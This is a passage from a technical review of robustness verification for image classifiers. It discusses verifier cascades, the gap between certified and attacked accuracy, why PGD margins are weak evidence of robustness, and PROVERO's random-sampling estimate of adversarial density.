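| 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% | 296 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% | 156 | 72 |

At the two smaller radii, the cascade saved time but certified no additional images. At ε = 0.25 it gained 14 points, equal to the linear verifier's entire certified accuracy, so the semidefinite verifier must have failed on all of those images. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often does not converge. Much of the gain may therefore come from numerical failures rather than from a difference in tightness.

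Maleki and colleagues do not state how many images they used, but every percentage is even, which would fit a sample of 50. The gain of 14 points would then be seven images. Their introduction gives an upper bound of 48% at ε = 0.25, while their PGD results imply 42%, which would leave 6 points undecided instead of 12. They also list exactly the same semidefinite results and running times for a second network, so these figures are in doubt.

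Cascades can also be slower than a single verifier, because an image that no verifier certifies goes through every stage. At ε = 0.25, a version of the cascade that kept all the constraints took 177 minutes per image, longer than the semidefinite verifier alone.

### Networks that verifiers can't handle

For large adversarially trained networks, the interval is almost as wide as it can be. A verifier certified none of the ten images tried on each adversarially trained CNN7. The RobustBench leader has an attacked accuracy of 75.28% and no certified figure, so its proven interval runs from 0% to 75.28%. BaB-Attack does not solve this problem, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to work inside a verifier and say that it is not meant for large vision models that verifiers cannot handle.

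The margin that remains after an attack is unreliable evidence of robustness because the true minimum may be lower. In the two-ReLU network, PGD can get stuck in the flat part with a margin of 1.9, although the true minimum is −0.1. Standard attacks can also overstate the minimum on adversarially trained networks. On four of their networks, Zhang and colleagues compared the margins for images that no attack had broken, and BaB-Attack reached noticeably smaller ones than the other attacks. The margin also depends on the scale of the scores, which can change without changing any label.

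A margin proves robustness only when combined with a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, as in SortNet. Without such a limit, one could compare leftover margins with the outcomes on images that a verifier has decided, but there are few such images when the verifier can decide almost none.

Random sampling does work on large networks. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) estimates the adversarial density, the share of the perturbation ball that the network mislabels. Its program, PROVERO, runs the network at random points until it can determine, with 99% confidence and a small tolerance, whether the density is below a chosen threshold such as 0.1%. PROVERO returned answers for nearly all the images tested on five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units, while the verifier used for comparison timed out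 on all five.

An image can be vulnerable even when the density of adversarial points around it is low. For example, the two-ReLU network at T = 1.999 is vulnerable, but its adversarial region covers only 0.025% of the square. The gap between worst-case and random perturbations is much larger in high dimensions. Take a linear classifier that gives equal weight to all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, and measure its margin in units of that weight times ε. An attacker who moves every coordinate in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 3,072 units. At a random point the changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √(3,072/3) = 32 units. If the margin at the original image is 320 units, the attacker can lower it by more than nine times that amount, but a random point would have to be ten standard deviations from the average to be adversarial, so no practical number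 of random samples would find one.

Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which the density stays below the threshold. This radius correlates well with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeds, with an average coefficient of 0.858 over 38 networks and 25 images per network. The correlation supports using the radius to compare the robustness of networks, but it gives no information about adversarial examples that PGD missed, because PGD's own results were the standard of comparison. Baluta and colleagues caution that their measure differs from the distance to the nearest adversarial example.
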